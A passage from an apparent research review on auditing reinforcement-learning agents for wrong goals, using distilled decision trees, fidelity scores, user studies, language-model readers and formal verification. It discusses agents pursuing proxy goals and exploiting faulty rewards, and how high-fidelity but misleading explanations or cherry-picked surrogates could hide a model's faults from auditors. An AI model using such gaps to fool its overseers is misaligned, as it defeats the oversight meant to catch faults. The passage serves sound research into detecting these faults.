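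The paper's figures make the diagnosis a little less certain. The agents that climbed averaged 4,050 points, while the unguided agents averaged 2,777, though with a wide spread. If punching earned more points, we would expect the climbers to score less. Perhaps the unguided agents learned an easy way to score and never found a better one, in which case the training was partly responsible.

Seaquest has a similar fault. Its manual tells the player to rescue as many divers as possible, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the game rewards the agent for killing enemies and gives no reward for individual divers saved. Neither the original network nor the program distilled from it took divers back to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the 32-node program to send the submarine up once it had a diver aboard. The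 share of games in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

An auditor could have misread the unedited program, because it does mention divers. Two of its tests compare a diver's height with a shark's, but the actions that follow are mostly ways of moving and shooting. An auditor who checked only whether the required cue appeared would have passed the program. The audit also has to follow each test through to the action and ask whether that action serves the goal.

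These two cases are reward faults because the agents did roughly what the designers had rewarded them for. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the Seaquest agent shows its fault in the game it trained on, so an auditor doesn't need a variant to see it. The INTERPRETER developers saw it by watching the network and the program play. Varying the training levels can fix an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it wouldn't fix the Seaquest agent, which would still get no reward for a rescue.

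An auditor can't tell from the policy alone which kind of fault it contains. A tree that never acts on the divers looks the same whether the reward omitted them or training happened not to require them, so the auditor also has to read the reward rule.

Repairing the reward can introduce a new fault. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, hoping that the agent would ski between them, but it learned to stop there instead. They had to add a second reward, for speed, to get it moving again.

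### Wrong goal or plain incompetence?

An agent stuck in front of lava hardly meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that it still be capable of the intended task, because it would have failed whatever goal it had.

The DistShift run in which the agent walked past the goal is more suggestive, since it resembles the CoinRun agent running past the coin. But Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava together, so their runs mix two possible failures. A cleaner test would move only the goal, to a square beside the agent's usual route. The agent can already walk that route, so if it passed the goal and carried on to the empty corner, that would be good evidence that it had learned the wrong goal.

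Pong is harder to classify. In NoEnemy the agents played no better than chance, which looks more like a loss of skill than skilled pursuit of another goal. The variant also hides the opponent that the agent was following, so it cannot test whether the agent would have kept following it. Delfosse and colleagues present the fault as a side-goal that agreed with the real goal in training. Dillies and colleagues describe agents that use the opponent's height to estimate the ball's, which sounds like the right goal combined with a bad way of locating the ball.

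LazyEnemy could provide better evidence, because the opponent remains visible. A researcher could measure how often the agent's paddle lines up with the stationary opponent. A close match would show that the agent was still using a skill, but on the wrong target. Langosco and colleagues' definition is behavioural, so nobody would have to decide what the agent was "really" after. The published results report how well agents and programs play in the variants, not how often the paddle lines up with the opponent.

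None of the four games is a clear example of goal misgeneralization under the strict definition. The failures in Kangaroo and Seaquest come mainly from faulty rewards, DistShift involves at least some incompetence, and the Pong results have more than one possible explanation. This may not matter much for a decision about release, since nobody would want to release a Pong player that fails when its opponent pauses. It matters more for the claim that reading policies can catch goal misgeneralization. The dangerous agents remain capable while pursuing the wrong goal, and the evidence that a reader would spot them is still indirect.

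### Simple games with known goals

The most obvious objection to these cases is that the games are simple. The goal of Pong fits in a sentence and only three things move on the screen, so the auditor's first step, writing down the goal and the cues it requires, took almost no effort. For an agent with a broad task, people might disagree about what belongs on that list, and therefore about which cues the policy lacks and which it uses but doesn't need.

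The researchers were also auditing agents they had trained themselves, in environments they knew well. None of these studies ran a blind trial, in which auditors receive a mix of faulty and sound agents without being told which are which, so none provides a miss rate. Delfosse and colleagues worked on nine Atari games but built variants only for Pong, so nobody knows whether their readings of the others missed anything. There is some reason to worry, because Dillies and colleagues say that agents commonly fail in simplified versions of Atari games, not just Pong.

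The false-alarm rate is unknown for a similar reason. Nobody in these studies assembled a set of agents known to be sound and counted how many a reader would flag. The researchers read some policies as sensible but did not check those readings in variants. For example, Delfosse and colleagues judge that the skiing tree, which steers by the distance to the left-hand flag, picks the correct action for the right reasons. They may well be right, but the agent that learned to stop between the flags would presumably need a similar test to reach them, so the test may not reveal which goal an agent has.

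The game Freeway shows how much an audit depends on its reader. The player has to get a chicken across a road without letting cars hit it. In the small Freeway program that INTERPRETER produced, the most important feature was the chicken's vertical speed, and the developers list this among the readings they consider clear. A more suspicious reader might have asked why the most important feature wasn't about the cars. Without testing the program in a variant of the game, we can't tell whether that reader would have found a fault or raised a false alarm.

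Defenders of the method can reply that researchers missed the fault for years, even though Pong is one of the most heavily studied games in the field and everybody knew its goal. Delfosse and colleagues cite a count in which researchers used the Atari collection more than the next eight benchmarks combined. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable. Researchers found the fault only when someone read a tree and wondered why it was measuring the distance between the paddles.

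Reading a policy can do more than confirm what the auditor already suspects. In DistShift it did little more than that, but in Pong it raised a suspicion that nobody seems to have had before, and results on the variant supported it. This is a single discovery, however, and it doesn't show how often a reader would miss such a cue or see one that isn't there.

The small number of objects in Pong probably helped as well, because a test on the opponent's paddle stands out when there are only two paddles and a ball. The odd subtractions in the Seaquest program would make it hard for an auditor to tell whether a test is an unnecessary cue, a poor substitute for a necessary one, or an accident of the fitting.

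## Testing whether the readable policy matches the agent

Before relying on a cue in a distilled tree, an auditor needs evidence that the tree matches the network. The usual evidence is fidelity, the share of situations in which the surrogate and the original agent choose the same action. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measure it on held-out states, which they keep back when fitting the tree:

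F = (1/N) · Σ 1[T(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over the N held-out states. T(s) is the tree's action in state s, π(s) is the original agent's, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a cart, researchers usually report the average squared difference between the two actions instead.

A high fidelity score can mean very little. If an agent presses the same button 95% of the time, a tree that always presses that button has a fidelity of 95% without using any cue. This problem occurs in practice. *ReShap* (2026), which reports agreement scores for three kinds of surrogate, leaves out two results because the recordings contained only one action. An auditor should therefore compare any fidelity score with that of a tree that always chooses the most common action.

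### Whose states to sample

The formula doesn't specify where the states come from. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, shows that this choice can change the result. The measure F_B uses the states that the original agent (the black box) visits when it plays, while F_W uses those that the surrogate (the white box) visits. The two can differ because a surrogate that makes a mistake ends up in states the agent would have avoided. Bewley also allows for a measure on hand-picked states of interest, for example those relevant to a particular question about the agent.

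Behaviour cloning fits the tree to states the agent visits, whereas DAgger and VIPER also use states the tree visits. Those extra states help a tree that has to play the game, but an auditor wants to understand the network, and a small tree may use nodes on bad situations the network never reaches. Bewley considers F_B the obvious default for interpreting an agent. It has a weakness for audits, because the agent will visit different states after release. The auditor wants F_B on those later states, and can only approximate it by running the agent in environment variants.

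Bewley uses the distinction to criticise VIPER's developers. They fitted their trees on states the surrogate visited and then, as he reads them, used the trees to prove that the network was stable and robust. He calls this debatable if the tree's training states don't represent those the network encounters.

The proof covers the policy that will run if the developer releases the tree. If the developer releases the network instead, the proof applies only where the two choose the same action. Even with a fidelity of 99.9%, the network would deviate from the tree on average once in a run of 1,000 steps, and that deviation may lead to a state that the tree would never have reached.

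### Why matching rewards is not enough

Many researchers compare the rewards of surrogate and agent instead of their actions. Bewley argues, following a 2004 critique by Zhou, that this is the wrong test for anyone who wants to understand the agent. Copying the agent's mistakes improves the surrogate's fidelity but lowers its performance. Bewley calls a surrogate that outperforms the agent "an actively bad result", because it may hide the agent's limitations.

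A surrogate's agreement with its agent can be a poor guide to how well it performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one surrogate for the game MsPacman agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time but played badly, while a tree for RoadRunner outscored its agent despite agreeing with it only 54.7% of the time. Bewley reports that in his earlier work on simulated driving, the largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The likely reason, given in *ORCAID* (2026), is that small deviations add up and lead to different paths.

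A readable policy can earn a perfect score and still act differently from the network it was distilled from. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree to imitate a network that balances a pole on a cart. Both the tree and the network kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, but the network applied smooth forces while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right. This was a student project, and its figures conflict, since it reports that the pole swung by about 0.5 radians, well past the 0.209 at which a run is supposed to end. Still, one would expect rapid switching from a tree that can only choose among a few fixed forces.

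Marton and colleagues also used rewards to measure how much distillation loses. They compared each trained model's reward in validation with the final readable policy's reward in testing, and expressed the drop as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. The table gives their results on five control tasks. SYMPOL trains its tree directly, and the last column shows results for an unconverted neural network.

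| Task | Distilled tree (depth 5) | Distilled tree (depth 8) | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.63 | 1.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Acrobot | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| LunarLander | 4.78 | 8.16 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| MountainCar | −2.01 | −1.17 | −1.04 | −0.04 |
| Pendulum | 13.12 | 4.10 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| Average | 3.45 | 2.53 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

The average Cohen's d values of 2.5 and 3.4 for distilled trees are very large, but nearly all of the loss comes from LunarLander and Pendulum. On MountainCar, the distilled trees did slightly better than the network they copied. The neural network lost nothing to conversion but also dropped sharply on Pendulum, so part of the effect there comes from comparing validation runs with test runs. Because Cohen's d divides by the spread, a larger loss can have a smaller effect size. On LunarLander, the depth-5 trees fell further than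 the depth-8 trees, to −197 rather than −150, but have the smaller effect size.

The table leaves out DistShift, the grid game in which Marton and colleagues found an agent following the wall. The distilled trees scored 0.952 and 0.954 there, and the network scored 0.951, so distillation lost no reward on the one task where they found a wrong goal. These scores don't show whether the trees kept the network's cue, because in the fixed training layout a tree that heads for the goal square would earn about the same as one that follows the wall. To find out, they would have had to compare the trees' actions with the network's in layouts where the goal moves.

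### When two cues nearly always agree

Comparing actions has a similar weakness. Suppose that the agent uses one cue and the tree uses another, and that the two cues recommend the same action in a share 1 − ε of the sampled states. The tree and the agent then match in all of those states, so

F ≥ 1 − ε,

even though they use different cues. Just as an agent loses little reward by pursuing the wrong goal if few training levels separate the goals, a tree loses little fidelity by using the wrong cue if few states separate the cues.

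Suppose a Pong agent follows the ball, and following the opponent's paddle instead would change its move in only 1% of states. An auditor tests two trees on 20,000 held-out states. The first follows the opponent's paddle and matches the agent in 19,800 states, a fidelity of 99%. The second follows the ball but is slightly too small, so it picks a wrong action in 2% of states, spread evenly, and has a fidelity of 98%. An auditor who keeps the tree with the higher fidelity will keep the one that follows the wrong cue.

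Following the ball and following the paddle lead to different actions in only 200 of the 20,000 states. In those 200, the ball-following tree matches the agent about 196 times and the paddle-following tree never does. Collecting more states in the same way wouldn't make the overall score more informative, because the paddle-following tree would still get 99% on two million states. The 200 states may also be weaker evidence than 200 independent states would be, since neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical and all 200 might come from a handful of rallies.

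These numbers are assumptions, but the near-perfect correlation between the two heights in the real game suggests that separating states are scarce.

The auditor can then make two errors. If the agent follows the ball but the tree tests the opponent's paddle, the auditor flags a sound agent. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle but the tree tests the ball, the auditor passes a faulty agent. Fidelity is just as high in both cases. The false alarm is easier to correct because it gives the auditor a reason to run the agent in the LazyEnemy variant, which would show that the agent is sound. When the tree tests the ball, the auditor has no reason to try the variant.

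The features the auditor supplies partly determine which cue ends up in the tree. Because CART chooses one test at a time, a cue that appears as a single clean number has an advantage over one that takes several tests to express.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove a version of this for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. They divide features into those that users want to see in an explanation, those that users would object to, and the rest. Their first theorem shows that an explanation can match a classifier perfectly and still mislead users about whether to trust it. A further theorem gives conditions under which a misleading explanation exists. Let L be the error of the best explanation of any kind. Let ε_R be the error of the best complex model that avoids the objectionable features, and ε_A the extra error from keeping those features out of that model's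 explanation. If

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

is no more than the error that users will tolerate, then some acceptable-looking explanation will pass. With an L of 2%, an ε_R of 1% and an ε_A close to zero, which they expect to be typical, the total is 4%. An auditor who demanded a fidelity of 96% could then be looking at an explanation that omits the very feature that matters.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how people react to a misleading explanation. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote an explanation that cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing this explanation than after seeing its actual rules. Because the explanation was designed to mislead, the figure doesn't show how often ordinary distillation would have this effect. The result does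 suggest that readers base their trust largely on which features they see, and people auditing a readable policy have to judge it in much the same way.

### Identical behaviour, different features

Work on the Rashomon effect suggests that even perfect fidelity would not settle whether the readable policy matches the agent. The statistician Leo Breiman used this name for the fact that very different models can fit the same data equally well, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as a set of models that share their training data and perform about equally well.

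Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, apply the idea to policies and require them to behave identically. In their test environment, a taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, changing only the random seed. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events, to list every state each network could reach and what it would do there. For 82 of the 100 networks, these states and actions were identical. This check is stronger than a fidelity score from a sample because it covers every state the networks can reach in the task.

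To see whether the 82 networks worked the same way internally, Gross and colleagues measured how much a small change in each of the ten input features would affect each network's output. The sensitivity rankings differed between networks. For example, some networks were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, while others were more sensitive to position. The rankings they print differ fairly modestly, and all put the same feature first. A sensitivity ranking is also only indirect evidence about which cue a network uses.

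Changing the task is more informative. The researchers tested five of these networks with more jobs to complete, and the table shows the probability that each network finishes them all.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
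| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An optimal policy would finish even ten jobs every time. Suppose an auditor distils network 2 into a tree that copies it perfectly on the five-job task. The same tree also copies networks 1 and 3 perfectly on that task, and those two never finish seven jobs. The auditor could not tell from the tree which of the three networks they were auditing, or how it would perform with more jobs.

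The failures are probably incompetence, since the networks had never seen a job count that high and nothing suggests they pursue a proxy goal. The environment is also small, and the networks learned by copying, not from reward. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, which did learn from reward, also came to prefer different cues when only the seed changed. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are "underdetermined" when several policies behave identically, so it is unclear which one to trust.

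### Changing the important features

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain through a Surrogate Model*, looked for evidence beyond matching actions. They trained agents to play 13 Atari games from pixels and fitted decision trees to the agents' choices. As input for the trees, they automatically divided each screen into sprites (patches of a single colour) and listed each sprite's position and speed.

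The trees matched the agents well in most games. On runs not used to fit the trees, fidelity ranged from 58% in Boxing to 99.9% in Kung Fu Master. But the runs differed mainly in how many moves the agent skipped at the start, so these were probably similar to the runs used for fitting. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, play became more varied and fidelity usually fell. In Seaquest, fidelity in cross-validation, which tests the tree on data left out of the fitting, fell from 93.2% to 66.2%.

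Sieusahai and Guzdial recognised that a surrogate might be "getting the right answer for the wrong reason". To test for this, they ranked the sprites by how much each contributed to the surrogate's prediction, then replaced the positions and speeds of the top 10% with values from other recorded states. From up to 800 altered versions of a state, they chose the one that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original prediction, then showed it to the original agent. If the agent relied on the same sprites, it should often change its action too.

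It did so 72% of the time on average, with rates from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms Pacman. The researchers take this as a sign that the surrogate and the agent base their decisions on much the same things.

The experiment lacks a control, however. The researchers report no results for moving sprites that were unimportant in the surrogate policy. An agent might change its action whenever anything on the screen jumps to a new place, particularly if it rates several actions almost equally. If moving unimportant sprites also changed the action 70% of the time, the average of 72% would be very weak evidence that the surrogate matches the agent.

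Comparing the games adds to the doubt. In Asterix, the tree matched the agent 95.7% of the time, but changing the sprites that were important to the surrogate affected the agent less than in any other game. In Boxing, where the tree was a poor match, these changes altered the agent's action 86% of the time. Sieusahai and Guzdial suggest that the surrogate identifies the right features even in games where it predicts badly. The Boxing agent may also be easily disturbed.

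The researchers ran this test with an ensemble of 100 trees, which an auditor couldn't read, although they expect a single tree to give similar results. When the top 10% contained several sprites, they moved them all together, so the results don't show which one mattered. For example, a Pong agent that changed its action 92.8% of the time could have been reacting to the ball or to the opponent's paddle.

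### Ways to find the right cue

The most direct improvement is to measure fidelity only in states that separate the cues. In the Pong example, this replaced a misleading lead of one percentage point with a result of 196 matches to none across 200 states. If those states were independent, a tree that truly matches the agent 98% of the time would nearly always score within about two points of that, so the auditor doesn't need many states. However, the auditor has to know both cues to pick them. Training may also contain no such states, as in CoinRun, and then someone has to build a variant of the environment.

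Adding random noise to the agent's actions is an easy way to collect more varied states, and Al-Tamari and Kadour used it to record how their network recovers from near-falls. But noise in the actions does not change the environment, so in CoinRun the coin would still be at the end of the level.

An auditor who can't name a second cue can still look at where the tree and the agent disagree. If the mismatches are scattered, the tree is probably too small. If most of them happen right after the ball bounces, when the opponent's paddle lags behind, one of them may be using a cue that the other doesn't.

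The auditor can also edit a state and check which action the original agent chooses. In Pong, the auditor could move only the opponent's paddle and see whether the agent's action changes, then put the paddle back and move only the ball. The surrogate suggests which features to edit, but the auditor tests the original network.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani ran roughly this kind of check on their explanations, including a tree distilled from a model that predicts diabetes risk. To check what the tree implied about giving up smoking, for example, they could change "smoker" to "non-smoker" for a large sample of patients and see how the original model's predictions changed. The tree agreed with the original model on all four answers they checked. A rule list for the same model got one of the four wrong.

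They did the same with a policy for balancing a pole on a cart. The tree's action depended on the cart's position along the track, which shouldn't matter. The simulation always started the cart from a similar position, so position and speed were strongly correlated and the policy could use either. The tree's actions again agreed with the original policy's, so in this case the reliance on position seems to have come from the policy and not from fitting the tree. The researchers warn that the policy may do badly if the cart starts somewhere else.

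Editing states requires more than recordings, because the auditor must be able to run the agent on any state. If the agent sees pixels, the auditor has to redraw the screen, and if it sees several frames at once, the edit has to be consistent across all of them. Some edited states could never occur in the game, and a network's response to an impossible screen may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. A careful auditor would therefore include a control that the Atari study lacked, making edits of a similar size to features that neither explanation uses. Each edit tests only a single choice, so the auditor needs a full run in a variant to find out whether the cue affects what the agent achieves.

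Fitting many surrogates and comparing them takes little computing time and can at least show that the data don't determine which cue the agent uses. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and counted how many tests were the same in each pair. On average, 52% matched with 2,000 sampled inputs for each test, and 67% matched with 20,000. With an older method, the figures were 22% and 25%. So even with the better method and the larger sample, about a third of the tests differed from one tree to another.

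Agreement among all the trees is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the same fitting method may pick the same convenient cue every time. The auditor can address this by forcing the trees to differ. One tree can use every input except the opponent's paddle, and another every input except the ball. If both reach about the same fidelity, the auditor can't tell from the recorded states which cue the agent uses. If fidelity drops a lot without the ball but not at all without the paddle, that is evidence that the agent uses the ball, though only in the kinds of state the auditor sampled.

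This also guards against a developer who picks the most innocent-looking of many high-fidelity trees and submits only that one. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied this problem in classifiers, where a fair-looking explanation can hide a model's unfairness. They found that such explanations also hold up on cases outside the group they were built to explain, so testing on new cases of the same kind may not expose them. They propose calculating how much unfairness varies among all the high-fidelity explanations. An auditor of policies could similarly measure how much dependence on the suspect cue varies among the high-fidelity trees. If it ranges from none to complete, a single tree is not evidence either way. The extra work is mainly in making sense of several trees instead of one.

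The last option is to release the readable policy itself. Developers then don't need to check that it matches a separate agent, but the loss in performance varies greatly with the task. On DistShift, Marton and colleagues' directly trained decision tree scored 0.939 to the network's 0.951, a difference few developers would mind. On LunarLander, the tree performed far worse than the network. Where the loss is small, releasing the tree is probably better than any amount of testing a surrogate.

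## Inspection by people, language models and formal verifiers

The auditor still has to check the surrogate or the policy for release for a wrong goal. A person or a language model can read it, or the auditor can use a solver, a program that proves statements about the policy. How well each of these works depends partly on how large the surrogate or policy is.

### How long a policy takes to read

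*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* evaluates programs of 16 to 64 nodes, which a person can follow by hand. A 64-node tree contains about 31 tests.

Harder tasks can require much larger trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled a separate tree for each of five simulated drones that exchange messages while hunting for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes (the nodes that hold tests) when its depth was limited to 15 tests, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20.

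The auditor can't just use a smaller tree, because fidelity drops. On 20,000 held-out decisions, the trees matched the networks 98.3% of the time at depth 20, 97.9% at depth 15 and 91.2% at depth 10. Even a tree of depth 10 can contain 1,023 tests. To reach this fidelity, the trees also needed 50 features that the researchers designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw observations, fidelity at depth 15 was 78.2%.

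How much a policy's size matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Kohler and colleagues distinguish working out a single action from reading the whole policy. A person can predict what a drone will do in one situation by following one path through its decision tree, which takes at most 15 comparisons, but ruling out a wrong goal requires considering all 1,800 tests. They measured both kinds of effort without human readers, by rewriting every policy as plain Python and recording how long one decision took to compute and how many bytes the program filled. Trees computed decisions faster than small neural networks, but a network's program could be shorter than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. Length matters to an auditor looking for an unknown goal, who has to read the whole policy.

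None of these studies timed a complete audit. For a rough estimate, suppose a reader needs one minute per test to work out which cue it uses and whether the resulting action serves the intended goal. The table applies this assumption to one reading of each of four policies.

| Policy | Tests | Reading time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| INTERPRETER program, 64 nodes | 31 | about half an hour |
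| VIPER's Pong tree, 769 nodes | 384 | 6.4 hours |
| One drone's tree, depth 15 | 1,800 | 30 hours |
| One drone's tree, depth 20 | 4,200 | 70 hours |

Reading all five drones' trees at depth 15 would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The assumption probably makes the estimates for large trees too low, because a test near the bottom matters only when every test above it has a particular result, and the reader has to remember all those results. The estimates also exclude the time needed to build and run environment variants to check suspicions.

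Farooq and Iqbal suggest keeping the full trees for the computer and having people read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes, found by tracing the paths that lead to collisions. These extracts are short enough to read, but the auditor has already decided that collisions are the danger. If a drone pursued a proxy goal without colliding with anything, the evidence would be in parts of the tree that nobody had extracted.

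Shortening a tree for display causes a similar problem. *ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three to keep them legible, but reports fidelity scores for the full trees. Nobody has measured how closely the printed versions, which an auditor would read, match the agent.

### How often people are right

INTERPRETER's developers asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare Pong policies produced by four methods. The practitioners rated how easily they could see which features mattered, how the policy used them, and whether the agent chose the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER scored highest on all three.

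These are opinions about readability, and the study did not test whether anyone could find a fault. The developers could easily have asked the practitioners whether anything looked wrong in the printed Pong program and counted how many pointed to the test on the opponent's paddle. A practitioner could have given the program the top score for showing the agent's reasons without noticing that one of them was bad.

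*ReShap* gave its participants a task with right and wrong answers. Fifty people saw four states from the game Ms. Pacman and a decision tree, and had to predict which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and trust in the tree. *ReShap* reports the results only as charts and doesn't state an overall accuracy. An earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, used the same design with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning.

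The questions also don't seem to match the tree printed in *ReShap*. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the worked example for the printed tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The tree in the 2025 version tests features 12, 4 and 2, with thresholds in the thousands, so the questions probably date from that version.

Even a perfect score on this task would be weak evidence that a participant could find a wrong goal. In one question, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. The 2025 tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. All three conditions hold, so the tree outputs action 7. A neural network computed these features from the screen. They have no explicit meaning, as the researchers acknowledge, so nobody knows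 what they stand for. A participant could answer all four questions correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing whether the agent was chasing food or running from ghosts.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to an auditor's task, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly. The researchers then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' choices and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing.

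Each person answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, so every kind received 400 answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
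| A map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% |

With the video, the best explanation in the study, participants did better than chance on all four goals, from 40.5% correct for eating dots to 69.3% for pills and ghosts. They were also more often right when they felt more confident. But only 11 of the 100 got all four video questions right. When the agent was trying to die, the goal a developer would most want to catch, 45% of the answers were correct, and most of the others said it was hunting ghosts or staying alive.

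The reward forecasts worked well for only one goal. About half the time, participants recognised the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other goals was close to chance. The influence maps misled participants, whose most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong.

Participants gave "confident" or "very confident" answers to 188 of the 400 questions about the influence maps, and about 24% of those answers were correct. When participants saw the sentence naming the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. How easy people found an explanation, and how well they thought they understood it, did not predict their accuracy either. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies of agents trained on different rewards, by Septon et al. and Huber et al., which also found that participants performed poorly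 but were highly confident. These results are a reason to give less weight to the ratings from the INTERPRETER study, which measured only what people thought of the policies.

None of the four explanations was an extracted tree or program, so the study is only indirect evidence about the proposed audit. An auditor with a readable policy can see every rule at once, whereas these participants saw an explanation of a single moment. They were also members of the public, and the median participant finished the survey in 14 minutes and 8 seconds, less than a minute per question. Some said afterwards that they found the instructions or the explanations confusing. A specialist who spends an afternoon on a 31-test program should do better.

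In one respect, though, the participants had an easier job than an auditor would, because the true goal was always one of four options on the screen. An auditor of the CoinRun agent would have had to come up with "moves right" without a list of options. A fair test of the proposed audit would give people readable policies from agents with known goals, ask what each agent's goal is without offering options, and count how many people name the right one.

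### Language models as readers

A language model could read 1,800 tests in minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for inspecting policies that are too long for people to read. There is very little evidence so far on how well this works.

*ReShap* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, to put its policies into words. The prompt contains the game's name, the feature values and the tree's structure, with instructions to trace the path step by step, state the resulting action and then translate the numbers into a reason that makes sense in the game. In the only tree example printed in the paper, the model traces three tests correctly and arrives at action 7. It explains that one feature was above its threshold and two were below, and that the agent treats this as a high-certainty situation for action 7. This explanation is accurate but leaves out what the agent is trying to do. Because the features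 have no meaning, it is hard to see what else the model could truthfully have written.

When the features do have names, a language model may describe the game instead of the policy. The INTERPRETER paper raises this objection to INSIGHT, a method that learns policies as polynomial equations and has a language model explain them. It suggests that the explanations come mostly from what the language model already knows about the task. It raises the same concern about SCoBots and calls for tests of whether language models can explain INTERPRETER's own programs without relying on such knowledge.

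This kind of error is worse for an audit than random noise. People who write about Pong say that players watch the ball. If a model fills in its description from memory, it will describe the program as following the ball, which is the intended goal, and the auditor will pass a program that follows the opponent's paddle. This is more likely with better-known games. These errors would raise the miss rate while leaving the false-alarm rate low, so the audit would look reliable to anyone who tried it only on sound agents.

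An auditor can edit the program to test whether a language model's description is based on the code or on prior knowledge of the game. In the Pong program, swapping the ball's height with the opponent's should change the description. If it doesn't, the description isn't based on the code. The auditor could also replace the variable names with neutral labels, have the model list which labelled quantities lead to which actions, and only then restore the names. This would prevent the model from using prior knowledge of the game to produce the list, but it also couldn't identify suspicious cues until the names were restored.

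Another safeguard is to require the model to make predictions that can be checked. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, did this for a related task, in which language models write a policy instead of reading one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro received a description of a small environment and wrote all the parameters of a neural network to act in it. They also had to list sample states with the action they intended for each, and the system ran the network on those states to catch mistakes. In all 18 runs across three environments, the first complete network achieved the best possible probability of success. An auditor could similarly ask a model to predict what a program will do in a few hundred states, preferably including unusual ones, and reject the model's description of the program if the predictions are wrong.

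Gross's result suggests that current models can reason in detail about small policies. But those models were given the goal and had to produce a policy that achieved it. An auditor's model has to infer an unknown goal from a policy, and none of these studies measured how often language models can do that.

In 2024, Bashir and colleagues proposed a different use of language models, which is to score a program's interpretability by how well a model can explain it. Kohler and colleagues consider this too slow for large experiments. If models explain familiar games from memory, a program could also score well just because its game is famous.

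### Proving a property

With formal verification, the auditor writes down a precise statement about the policy, called a property, and a solver either proves it or returns a counterexample. Kohler and colleagues give an example from LunarLander. When the spacecraft is close to the ground, the policy should never fire an engine that pushes it downwards. Let B be the set of states close to the ground, A the set of forbidden actions and π(s) the policy's action in state s. The solver looks for a state that breaks the rule:

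find s in B such that π(s) is in A.

If such a state exists, the solver returns it, and the auditor can see where the policy goes wrong. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds for every state in B, whereas ordinary testing covers only the states that somebody tried.

Trees are convenient for this kind of question. If each test compares one feature with a number, each leaf covers a box of states, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. The solver only has to check whether any box with a forbidden action overlaps B. For a Pong tree with 32 leaves and 20 features, that means comparing 640 pairs of ranges, which a computer does almost instantly. A neural network is harder to check because each unit can be on or off, so the number of combinations can double with every unit added.

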